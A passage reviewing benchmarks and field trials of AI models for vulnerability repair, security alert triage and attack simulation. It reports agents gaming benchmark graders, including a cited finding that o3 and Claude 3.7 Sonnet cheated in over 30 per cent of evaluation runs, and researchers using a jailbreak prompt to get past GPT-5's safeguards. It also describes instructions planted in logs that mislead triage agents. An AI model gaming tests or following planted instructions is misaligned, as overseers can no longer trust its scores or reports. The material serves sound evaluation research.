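About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. The developers had written the older tests before anyone knew about the bug, so those tests caught few of these faulty patches.

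Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong if the patch blocks an attack that people are already using. Failing a developer's test doesn't prove that a patch is unsafe, since the test may require a particular output that wasn't in the bug report. Le and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality, but it isn't a strict one, because a patch can pass an incomplete test and still be wrong.

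Graders also reject good patches. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed the flaw and added its own test to a file that the developers had also changed. The grading script couldn't merge the two versions and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32 per cent of cases in a full run. In other runs, Claude Code sent each command to a second model for a safety check, but the researchers' set-up didn't connect to that model, so every command was delayed by about two minutes and large projects ran out of time. Without the network logs, these failures would have looked like a weakness of the main model.

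Pogorelec suggests that buyers of AI repair tools ask vendors how they counted timeouts and errors in the grading software, and whether a score includes the maintainers' own tests.

### Finding and fixing without a diagnosis

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the agent much less information than PatchBench, which provides a working proof of concept and a crash report. It has 250 tasks in eight programming languages. In each task, the agent receives a real open-source project with planted vulnerabilities and an instruction that describes the system and the attackers it faces. The agent has an hour to find and repair the flaws, without being told their type, location or number.

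The grader attacks the planted flaws and then tests whether the software still works normally. The patch has to pass both parts, so an agent can't succeed by, for example, switching off downloads on a file server. The flaws cover 185 weakness types, including access control and authentication, which is a much wider range than the memory errors in CyberGym.

Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 67.1 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder (66.1), Gemini 4 Argon (65.0) and GPT-6 Astra (64.2). With 250 tasks the margin of error is about 6 points, so this order may be due to chance. Opus 5.5 solved 79.2 per cent of the tasks at least once in four attempts, and Astra solved 72.8 per cent. Astra was more consistent, passing all four attempts on 138 tasks compared with 132 for Opus. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 57.6 per cent at about 4 cents an attempt, compared with $1.85 for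 Opus.

The grading script alone determines the final scores, so the researchers put a lot of work into checking it. Panels of AI judges assessed patched projects, and people reviewed the cases where a panel's verdict differed from the script's result. The researchers added more attacks where the script had accepted an incomplete repair. They also replaced requirements for the structure of one particular fix with checks of the program's behaviour.

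The researchers published 100 tasks and kept 150 private. The agents' scores on the two sets differ by 2.7 points on average, so there is little sign yet that the public tasks are easier.

CWE-bench still doesn't test half of a triager's job, recognizing harmless code, because every project contains a planted flaw. An agent that "repairs" ten harmless pieces of code along with the faulty one gets full marks, as long as the software still works. In a company, someone would have to review all eleven changes. Adding some projects without planted flaws and counting unnecessary changes would give an estimate of the false-positive rate.

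### Testing what an attacker must not be able to do

All these tests depend on flaws the test-maker already knows about, so the grader usually can't credit an agent for finding a new one. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what the software must guarantee. For the home-automation app Home Assistant, one guarantee is that no other app on the phone can change the phone's recorded location, because the system can unlock the front door when the owner arrives home.

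The researchers wrote 495 such checks, called probes, for 13 Android apps. An agent explores an app and submits one attack. The grader resets the app to a known state, runs the attack and then uses the probes to inspect the phone and the server. If the recorded location has changed, the probe for that guarantee triggers, whatever method the agent used. One agent triggered it through a previously unreported flaw, now CVE-2026-54318.

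Each of five agents attacked every app both as a malicious app on the victim's phone and as a remote user with an ordinary account. With only the packaged app, GPT-5.6 Sol triggered a probe in 7 of 13 apps as a malicious app and in 2 of 12 as a remote user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 6 of 13 as a malicious app. Access to the source code raised the agents' combined success rate only from 28.8 to 32.8 per cent.

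The suite includes 81 generic probes for events such as a crash or the leak of a planted secret, but the 80 successful malicious-app runs triggered none of them. In every case, the evidence came from a probe written for that particular app.

Counting triggered probes doesn't give the number of flaws, because one flaw can trigger several probes and different flaws can trigger the same one. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the two-version check again, replaying each successful attack on builds with and without a known fix. The attacks involved 19 distinct vulnerabilities. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 unreported flaws in total, and maintainers had confirmed 12 of them.

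Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0 per cent of runs and Opus 5 in 42.4 per cent, even though the researchers had Anthropic's special access for security work. The other agents' available transcripts contained no refusals. The Claude scores therefore reflect Anthropic's safeguards as well as the models' ability. The same applies to CWE-bench, where a blocked request counts as a failure.

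Probes could be useful in triage itself, because they don't need a fixed version of the software. A maintainer could run the proof of concept from a new report against the project's own probes to see which guarantee it breaks, if any, and group reports by what they demonstrate, without relying on the reporters' claims. This would help with the overrating described earlier, in which models treat possible damage as proven.

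But someone has to decide what the software should guarantee, and that took the researchers about 30 hours per app. The probes also need updating as the software changes. If an attack triggers no probe, it may still have broken a guarantee that nobody wrote down. The researchers chose the guarantees partly based on trial runs by agents, so the probes may be better at catching the sort of attack that agents already tend to find.

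### Credit for partial progress

Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that never triggered a flaw gets the same grade as one that failed at the last step of a full attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, ExploitBench, the test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, distinguishes the two by placing flags along the stages of known attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An agent collects each flag when it reaches that stage.

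Staged grading shows partial progress on tasks that few models can finish, but it makes average scores harder to interpret. On a test with five equally weighted stages, a score of 40 per cent could mean that the model completed two-fifths of the attacks, or that it finished two stages of every attack and completed none.

Triage mostly needs the early stages, where the agent shows that the flaw exists and that an input can reach it. The later stages help establish severity. A working demonstration confirms a reporter's claim that a crash could let an attacker run code, but the lack of one doesn't refute the claim, because a more skilled attacker may succeed. Maintainers rarely need a complete attack before they fix a flaw, and a working one is dangerous and has to be kept secret. A high score on ExploitBench is therefore better evidence of what a model could do for an attacker than of how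 well it would triage reports.

### When the agent can change the grade

The grading program may have flaws, which Abdelnabi and colleagues call benchmark vulnerabilities. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool for finding them. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, list the weaknesses and then write a program that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. That program may use only what a model could see and do in a normal run.

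BenchJack audited ten popular agent benchmarks, none of them specifically about security, and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. It reported 219 flaws in eight classes. The most damaging flaws arose when the agent and grader shared an environment, or when the grader accepted results that the agent could have altered. In other cases, the agent could access the answers, the grader executed material that the agent had supplied, or the agent had more access than it needed. The remaining classes concern scoring: loose text matching, rules that an incomplete answer can satisfy, and language-model judges that an answer can manipulate.

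The audit measures what an agent could do and doesn't establish how many published scores came about this way. But the paper cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated in more than 30 per cent of evaluation runs.

Agents can tamper with tests of patching more easily than with tests of reproduction. In CyberGym's reproduction task, the agent submits an input, and the grader runs it on builds that the agent hasn't touched. In a patching test, the grader has to build and run a program that the agent has changed. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for vulnerability repair and found four that run a project's existing tests on the agent's copy of the code, where the agent could have edited or deleted those tests.

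Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks, using a second coding agent to write the fixes. One round blocked nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones when it audited the repaired versions. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already separated the agent from the grader, scored answers by fixed rules and accepted results in a strict format. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share was below 10 per cent on all four, and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, no patch was enough, and the test-makers would have to redesign the benchmark.

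The researchers offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for new tests, including whether the test-maker tried to cheat the test before releasing it. A test that passes such a trial may still be vulnerable. BenchJack and the repairing agent both ran on Claude Code, so a rate of zero means only that one agent found no further way past the other's repairs. A different or stronger agent might find one.

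## Investigating alerts in a security operations centre

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, investigate events that are already over, using whatever the systems recorded at the time. They rarely have anything they can run to check an alert, whereas a triager who doubts a vulnerability report can often run the proof of concept.

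### From alert to verdict

Suppose a hospital's monitoring software raises an alert because someone has used the backup system's access key from a country where the hospital has no staff. An analyst opens the alert and searches the hospital's logs, which a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects in one place. She checks where people have used the key before and what this person did with it in the following hour. If she finds that a contractor tests the backups from abroad every month, she closes the alert. If the person copied patient records, or if she can't find a harmless explanation, she escalates the alert to a more experienced colleague.

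An analyst investigating an alert has to use evidence scattered across the logs of many machines to determine whether an attack happened. In vulnerability triage, most of the evidence for whether the software has a flaw is in the report and the code. A search of the logs that finds nothing may mean that nothing happened, that the analyst searched the wrong hour, or that no system recorded the event.

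Most alerts are harmless, even though the rule that raised them usually worked as intended. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls these alerts "benign triggers", meaning that the activity matched a suspicious pattern but was legitimate in that organisation. It notes that analysts at large organisations handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost none of which are confirmed as break-ins. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) argues that analysts' attention, not computing power, limits such a team, and therefore measures how many attacks a system finds before it has raised ten false alarms a day.

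### When the evidence comes with the alert

The simplest way to test a model on this work is to give it the alert and the evidence together. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, did this for 135 alerts in their benchmark, SIABench. To generate the alerts, they split recorded network traffic from two public research datasets into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two free intrusion-detection programs on them. The model gets one alert, the matching traffic file and a set of command-line tools, and has to decide whether the alert is a true or false positive. The correct answers come from the datasets' records of which traffic was malicious.

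One dataset supplied 100 alerts and the other 35:

| Model | Attacks recognised, set of 100 | Harmless alerts dismissed, set of 100 | Attacks recognised, set of 35 | Harmless alerts dismissed, set of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
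| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

These are high scores for models from 2025 and earlier, but the sets are very small. A score of four out of five is compatible with a true recognition rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. DeepSeek-Reasoner classified 30 of the 35 alerts in the smaller set correctly, the same score a program would get by dismissing every alert. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but its underlying false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent, which would mean nearly 400 false alarms a day in a centre that receives 10,000 harmless alerts daily.

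SIABench also has 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions in total, which Jajodia and colleagues adapted from training exercises for junior analysts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 82 per cent of the questions per investigation, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25.

Many of the original questions gave away part of the answer. One asked which address was responsible for a port scan, an attempt to find out which services a machine offers. The researchers changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, where it came from. GPT-4o-mini named the wrong address when given the original question, but when given the new version it counted connections to each port and named the right address.

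GPT-5's safeguards flagged the questions as violating OpenAI's policy, so the researchers used a known jailbreak prompt to get answers. An ordinary customer might therefore get worse results from the same model.

### When the agent has to search

In ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues made the agent decide where to look instead of giving it the right traffic file. They replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a live SIEM. The agent starts with one alert and can search for related alerts, follow a user or address through the logs, count events and look for unusual spikes. It then dismisses or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 come from the attack.

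The researchers tried five ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest searched up to three times and then answered. It had the best F1 score, 0.744, but missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The others searched in longer loops, took a majority vote among three investigations, or reviewed their own answers, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.371 to 0.625.

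Many of the missed attacks followed empty searches. One agent chose each search based on the result of the last. When none of its searches returned any records, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search did. Some of these attacks may have been harder to investigate, but the researchers later built an agent that found records for every attack alert. The earlier agents had treated searches that missed these records as evidence that nothing had happened.

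Asking agents to check their own work lowered their accuracy. One agent that reviewed its decisions corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct answers to wrong ones. Another, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132. The agents also didn't search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

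Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. The first investigates and commits to a verdict, the second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier agents did. With the same model, it missed only 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and reached an F1 of 0.958. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts and cost about 11 cents per alert investigated.

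The debate between the roles probably explains little of this improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first role alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, and the difference could be due to chance. The first role also used less than a fifth as much text as the full system. It is instructed to try other search terms when a search returns no results, and to escalate if the alert itself contains signs of an attacker's tools. These instructions may explain much of the improvement.

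They also happen to suit this sample. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's, without searching the logs. In a second recorded scenario with 337 alerts, AIDA found 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is some evidence that its method works on other attacks, although both scenarios come from the same family of datasets.

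### The same verdict with different evidence

A correct verdict doesn't prove that an agent investigated the alert. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services use the term "alert parroting" for when an agent restates the alert and adds a verdict without finding anything new. Their benchmark, *SIR-Bench*, scores the evidence separately from the verdict. For each case, security engineers list the facts that a thorough investigation should establish. A fact counts as new if it wasn't in the alert, it helps show whether an attack happened, and the agent had to use a tool to find it.

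Suppose the hospital's alert marked the start of a real attack, and the engineers list six facts about it. Two are in the alert: the key belongs to the backup system, and someone used it from an unfamiliar address. The other four are that the attacker used the key to take on an administrator's role, download patient letters, create a new user account and switch off some of the logging.

Agent A writes that someone used the backup system's key from an unfamiliar address, that this suggests theft, and that the alert is a real attack. Agent B reports the same two facts. It also searches the logs and finds the administrator's role, the download and the new account, but misses the change to the logging.

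| | Verdict | All expected facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | correct | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Agent B | correct | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

A test that graded only verdicts would give the agents the same score. At the hospital, Agent A's report might lead a colleague to disable the stolen key but leave the attacker's new account in place. If the contractor had been testing the backups, Agent A would still have written the same report, and its verdict would have been wrong.

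To decide whether an agent has reported an expected fact, SIR-Bench compares wording, using a measure called ROUGE-L. It looks for the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, and a score above 0.42 counts as a match. The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed best with human graders, in 91.3 per cent of cases. In its usual form, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / total words in both sentences

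If the expected fact is "The stolen key downloaded patient letters from the archive", an agent that writes "The stolen key never downloaded patient letters from the archive" scores 0.95, although it says the opposite. A correct answer in different words, "Someone exfiltrated correspondence using the compromised credential", scores only 0.13. The high agreement with human graders suggests that such cases are uncommon, but someone could still raise an agent's score by training it to imitate the engineers' wording.

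Other tests make parroting harder in different ways. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) links pieces of evidence from security logs in a graph. The agent gets one piece as background and must find another, so it can't answer by repeating what it was told. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. An agent that recognises a large attack would have to explain its type by citing at least two separate pieces of evidence, such as log entries. The proposal has no results yet. Elastic, which sells security software, checks which tools a model used, to catch a model that claims to have looked up a suspicious file when it hasn't.

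### Rebuilding incidents without customer data

SIR-Bench's 794 cases are based on 129 patterns in AWS's internal records of security incidents. The researchers removed everything that could identify a customer and kept the order of the attacker's steps, the arrangement of the systems and the kinds of log entries they produced. Their software then builds similar systems in a controlled cloud environment and attacks them from a separate account. The test therefore uses real logs from a staged attack instead of customers' own logs.

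A language model generated an average of about six cases from each pattern by changing names, regions, times and some of the attacker's methods. Engineers reviewed the cases and rejected about 15 per cent. Because so many cases share a pattern, they provide less independent evidence than 794 separate incidents would.

The harmless cases are less closely based on the original records. When an incident had been a false alarm, the researchers added malicious actions to turn it into a real attack. They then created the test's 319 harmless cases from legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as a partner company's access to shared files. In each one, a thorough investigation will turn up clear evidence that the activity was innocent, but real analysts can't count on finding such evidence.

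Begimher and colleagues tested only AWS's own agent. It recognised 97.1 per cent of the 475 attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of the harmless alerts. They estimate that human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of harmless alerts, based on AWS's daily operations rather than the same cases. Six out of ten SIR-Bench cases are attacks. If only one in a hundred alerts were an attack, the agent would, at the same error rates, send analysts about 27 harmless alerts for every real attack.

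The agent was much worse at finding evidence than at reaching correct verdicts. The paper reports that it found 41.9 per cent of the new facts the engineers expected it to find in attack cases, but that is also the figure for the best of the four attack categories, so the overall figure should be lower. Weighting the categories by their number of attacks gives about 34 per cent. The overall figure for dismissing harmless alerts has the same problem, and the category figures imply about 69 per cent.

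In cases where someone ran a malicious file, the agent recognised 96.3 per cent of the attacks but found only 18 per cent of the new facts. It also misclassified more than half of the harmless alerts in this category as attacks. The logs available to the agent record changes to cloud services but not what happens inside a machine, so the agent often had little evidence and seems to have assumed there was an attack. A high recognition rate can therefore come from caution as well as skill. Counting the tools the agent used wouldn't have revealed this, since it used every expected tool in every case.

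### What replayed attacks leave out

Replayed data rarely contain the knowledge an analyst gains from years of working at the hospital, such as that the contractor tests the backups on the first Monday of the month. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest giving agents access to staff roles, maintenance plans and records of approved changes. Begimher and colleagues say they are working on adding context to the agent's decisions. SIABench's alerts come with only a traffic file, so the agent cannot learn what is normal in the organisation.

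None of the three benchmarks lets the agent ask anyone a question, although a call to the contractor might resolve the hospital's alert in a minute. Begimher and colleagues list cooperation between people and agents as future work, and Tsegai and colleagues want to study how analysts use AIDA's records. Neither proposal involves asking the person behind the suspicious activity. Cai and colleagues would include messages to the IT helpdesk, such as a complaint that files won't open. The agent would then have reports of what staff noticed, but still couldn't ask them for details.

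A recorded attacker also can't react to the defender, whereas a real one may delete logs or write text into them to mislead an AI agent. Jajodia and colleagues explicitly assume the evidence is intact. Begimher and colleagues leave tests with planted instructions to future work. Tsegai and colleagues mention that attackers may influence the evidence but don't test this.

Canale did test this, in a simulation of a large technology company's systems. A language model that could close alerts removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it saw, but also between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks. It removed even more attacks when the simulated attacker left innocent-sounding explanations in the logs. The system missed fewer attacks when Canale sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, whatever the model concluded. The complete system found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day,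 but only 17 per cent of attacks of types he hadn't used to tune it. He considers the positive results best cases because the simulated logs are complete and easy to connect.

Models given misleading evidence can also make the opposite mistake and act too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, with instructions planted in the evidence, and let them take actions such as disconnecting a machine. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, with a false-positive rate of 82.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5 per cent of incidents, with a false-positive rate of 45 per cent. Whenever the models acted, they had correctly identified the real threat, so a test that asked only for a verdict would not have revealed the problem. In a hospital, disconnecting a machine needlessly could do as much harm as the attack.

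## Comparing test scores with results in live work

A test score measures how well a model performs under fixed conditions. Learning whether the model helps a security team requires seeing what happens when people use it on real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has published both kinds of evidence.

### Time horizons and simulated networks

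For each task in one of its test suites, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

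This suite has too few long tasks to show how much better. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six at every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, because without this cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

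AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack. In "The Last Ones", a model attacks a small company network in 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Neither network had active defenders, and AISI noted that the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert.

In Zero Energy, a harder range, the model has to take control of a fictional company's research systems. The range has stronger security controls and no planted route to the target, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2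 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations about its test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside. All 23 successes were on the same small network, so they don't show how often the models would succeed elsewhere.

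Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

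Even if the ranges included defenders, they would still test how well a model attacks, and a false lead does little harm in an attack. But if a triager forwards ten false leads, ten maintainers have to investigate them.

### A month on government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's science and technology department, describes a trial of frontier models on real code in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. For a month, nine government organisations joined weekly hackathons to search public government code for unknown vulnerabilities, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

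One critical flaw was in an automated workflow on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anyone could start the workflow by writing a specially structured comment on a proposed change, and the workflow then used the comment's text in a step that ran code. An outsider could have used this to run their own code and perhaps steal the credentials stored there. GitHub's usual protection against unknown contributors didn't help because it applies to proposed changes, not comments on them.

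The teams chose their own methods. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line by hand. Another team ran ordinary code scanners first and gave the model the results as leads. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions.

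The centre's main lesson is that models work best on narrow tasks within a structured process, and that this process matters more than which recent model is used. It published no scores to support the second claim, and in PatchBench the model mattered about as much as the harness. The centre also found that agents produce findings far faster than people can check them. Badly planned runs wasted tokens on unimportant targets, weak filtering left busy security staff to sort through the findings, and each real flaw still needed a patch.

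The £13,000 is therefore only part of the cost. If someone spent two hours checking each finding, at £50 an hour, that would add £40,700, about three times the cost of the tokens. The centre hasn't published how many hours staff spent on checking.

The trial had no control group, so it is unclear how many of the 407 flaws the same specialists would have found in a month with scanners alone. Some were already known and under control, but the centre doesn't say how many. It also hasn't published a false-positive rate, so we can't tell how many suggestions the teams had to reject.

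Nobody knows how many flaws the teams missed, either, but comparing their lists gives an estimate. Suppose two teams search the same repository separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If its 30 flaws are also half of the total, there are about 60. Together, the teams found 50 and missed about 10. The true total is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for both teams to find, especially if they use the same model.

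The centre plans a second phase with more departments, other models and code that isn't public. It could collect these figures by giving some teams only scanners and asking two teams to search some of the same repositories.

### The Institute's own cloud platform

AISI also tried the models on itself. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging version of its research platform, a separate copy with no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data. AISI used three methods:

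- A coding agent reviewed the source code.
- An autonomous agent probed the running system.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each of its actions.

The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports. But when an engineer who knew the code examined them, many were less serious than the model had claimed, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others did not account for a safeguard elsewhere in the code. Sorting these reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this method used the most human hours.

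Each of the other two methods uncovered a serious misconfiguration. An ordinary user could combine five steps to get into other people's work without those people doing anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The ranges also test the skill of combining steps, so this is some evidence that range results carry over to real systems. However, AISI doesn't name the model or report how many findings each model made, so outsiders can't check whether the models with the best range scores also did best here.

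The exercise platform also had the same monitoring as the live system, whereas "The Last Ones" has no monitoring. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected unusual traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't say whether the alerts would have come early enough for someone to stop the attack.

### From suspected flaw to patch

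Anthropic's search of open-source software is much larger. On its dashboard for 2 November 2026, Anthropic gives the number of findings by its Claude models at each stage:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

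The firms reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that a model recorded and nobody had yet checked, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of the 31,590 unreviewed ones is real, to 99 per cent, if all of them are. The reviewed findings are a poor guide to the rest because Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious. The security company Echo raised the same problem with the figures for May, when the firms had confirmed 90.8 per cent of 1,900 findings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

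Anthropic also counts a report as "confirmed" if it is a duplicate or describes a real bug that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. A triager would probably close many of these reports.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers rather than through the firms, some of them because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false positives.

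Maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the findings reported to them, but the rest may still be valid. Maintainers hadn't yet acknowledged 1,452 of the reports, and after accepting one, they still have to write, test and release a fix. They can also decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing. Anthropic considers patches a better sign of impact than the firms' confirmations, but a slow one.

The backlog of unreviewed candidates is also growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, the models produced 14,947 more candidates and the firms reviewed 4,476, so the backlog grew by half, from 21,119 to 31,590. VulnCheck warned in June that other researchers, or attackers, could find the same flaws while they awaited review. Garrity later found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

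Garrity also compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. About five months into Project Glasswing, the ledger had 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, which led him to question the confirmation rate, then 91.4 per cent. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, more than twice the ledger's total. Garrity also mentions that of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives.

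The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn if it repeats a known issue or if an edit has moved it to a new entry. Five reports to curl are too few to establish an error rate. The gap between 421 and 202 is harder to explain, and Anthropic doesn't mention it in its notes on the dashboard. It does say there that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so maintainers had received reports of some flaws more than once.

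In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised the question of false alarms on Schneier on Security, and the dashboard's figures for the reviewed findings give only a partial answer. They also expected Mythos to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the firmware of medical devices. Anthropic's figures can't be used to test that because they cover open-source projects. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits, and a small one would be enough to answer the question about false alarms. An outside body could check 300 of the unreviewed candidates, chosen at random, whereas the firms have already reviewed 21 times as many. The margin of error would be at most 6 percentage points.

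### A trial on incoming reports

None of this evidence compares the same work with and without a model. Elastic's use of a model on its bug-bounty reports is closer to daily triage. The company received more than 1,390 such reports in the first half of 2026. Elastic instructs the model to consider who the realistic attacker is and what access that person already has, which should help counter exaggerated severity. Elastic reports that the system's decisions matched its engineers' on 85 per cent of 764 closed reports, and that the system costs about $2 per report. But Elastic repeatedly adjusted the system's rules using all of its more than 3,300 past reports, which probably include the 764, so agreement on new reports may be lower. The 85 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reports were valid.

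Even an accurate model may not save time. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers were 19 per cent slower when they could use AI tools, largely because they had to check and correct the output. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) cites this trial and reports a study of people analysing compiled programs. In that study, vulnerability detection was the worst use of a language model because false positives harmed people's trust and performance.

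Analysts may also use a model for work that triage tests don't grade. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common purpose was understanding commands (31 per cent), followed by writing and editing text (22 per cent).

Suppose the fictional company, which receives about 500 reports a year, wants to know whether a model helps its analysts. It forms two teams with equal working hours and gives each its own queue. A program assigns incoming reports to the queues at random but keeps related reports together. One team uses the model, and halfway through the trial the teams swap, so that a difference in skill doesn't decide the result. If they shared a queue, time saved with the model would also shorten the wait for the other team's reports. The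 company then compares four results:

- **Time per report** includes the time analysts spend checking the model's answers.
- **Missed serious flaws** come to light when reviewers reread a random sample of each team's dismissed reports, without knowing which team handled them. The company also counts flaws that it learns about later from another reporter or an attack.
- **Reversed decisions** are verdicts, severity levels or owners that someone later changes, for example after the reporter objects.
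- **Age of the backlog** is the median age of open reports, measured every week. A team can lower it by dismissing too many reports, so the figure means little without the number of missed flaws.

A year may be long enough to measure the time saved. If a report takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of an hour, the company needs about 250 reports per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of 15 minutes.

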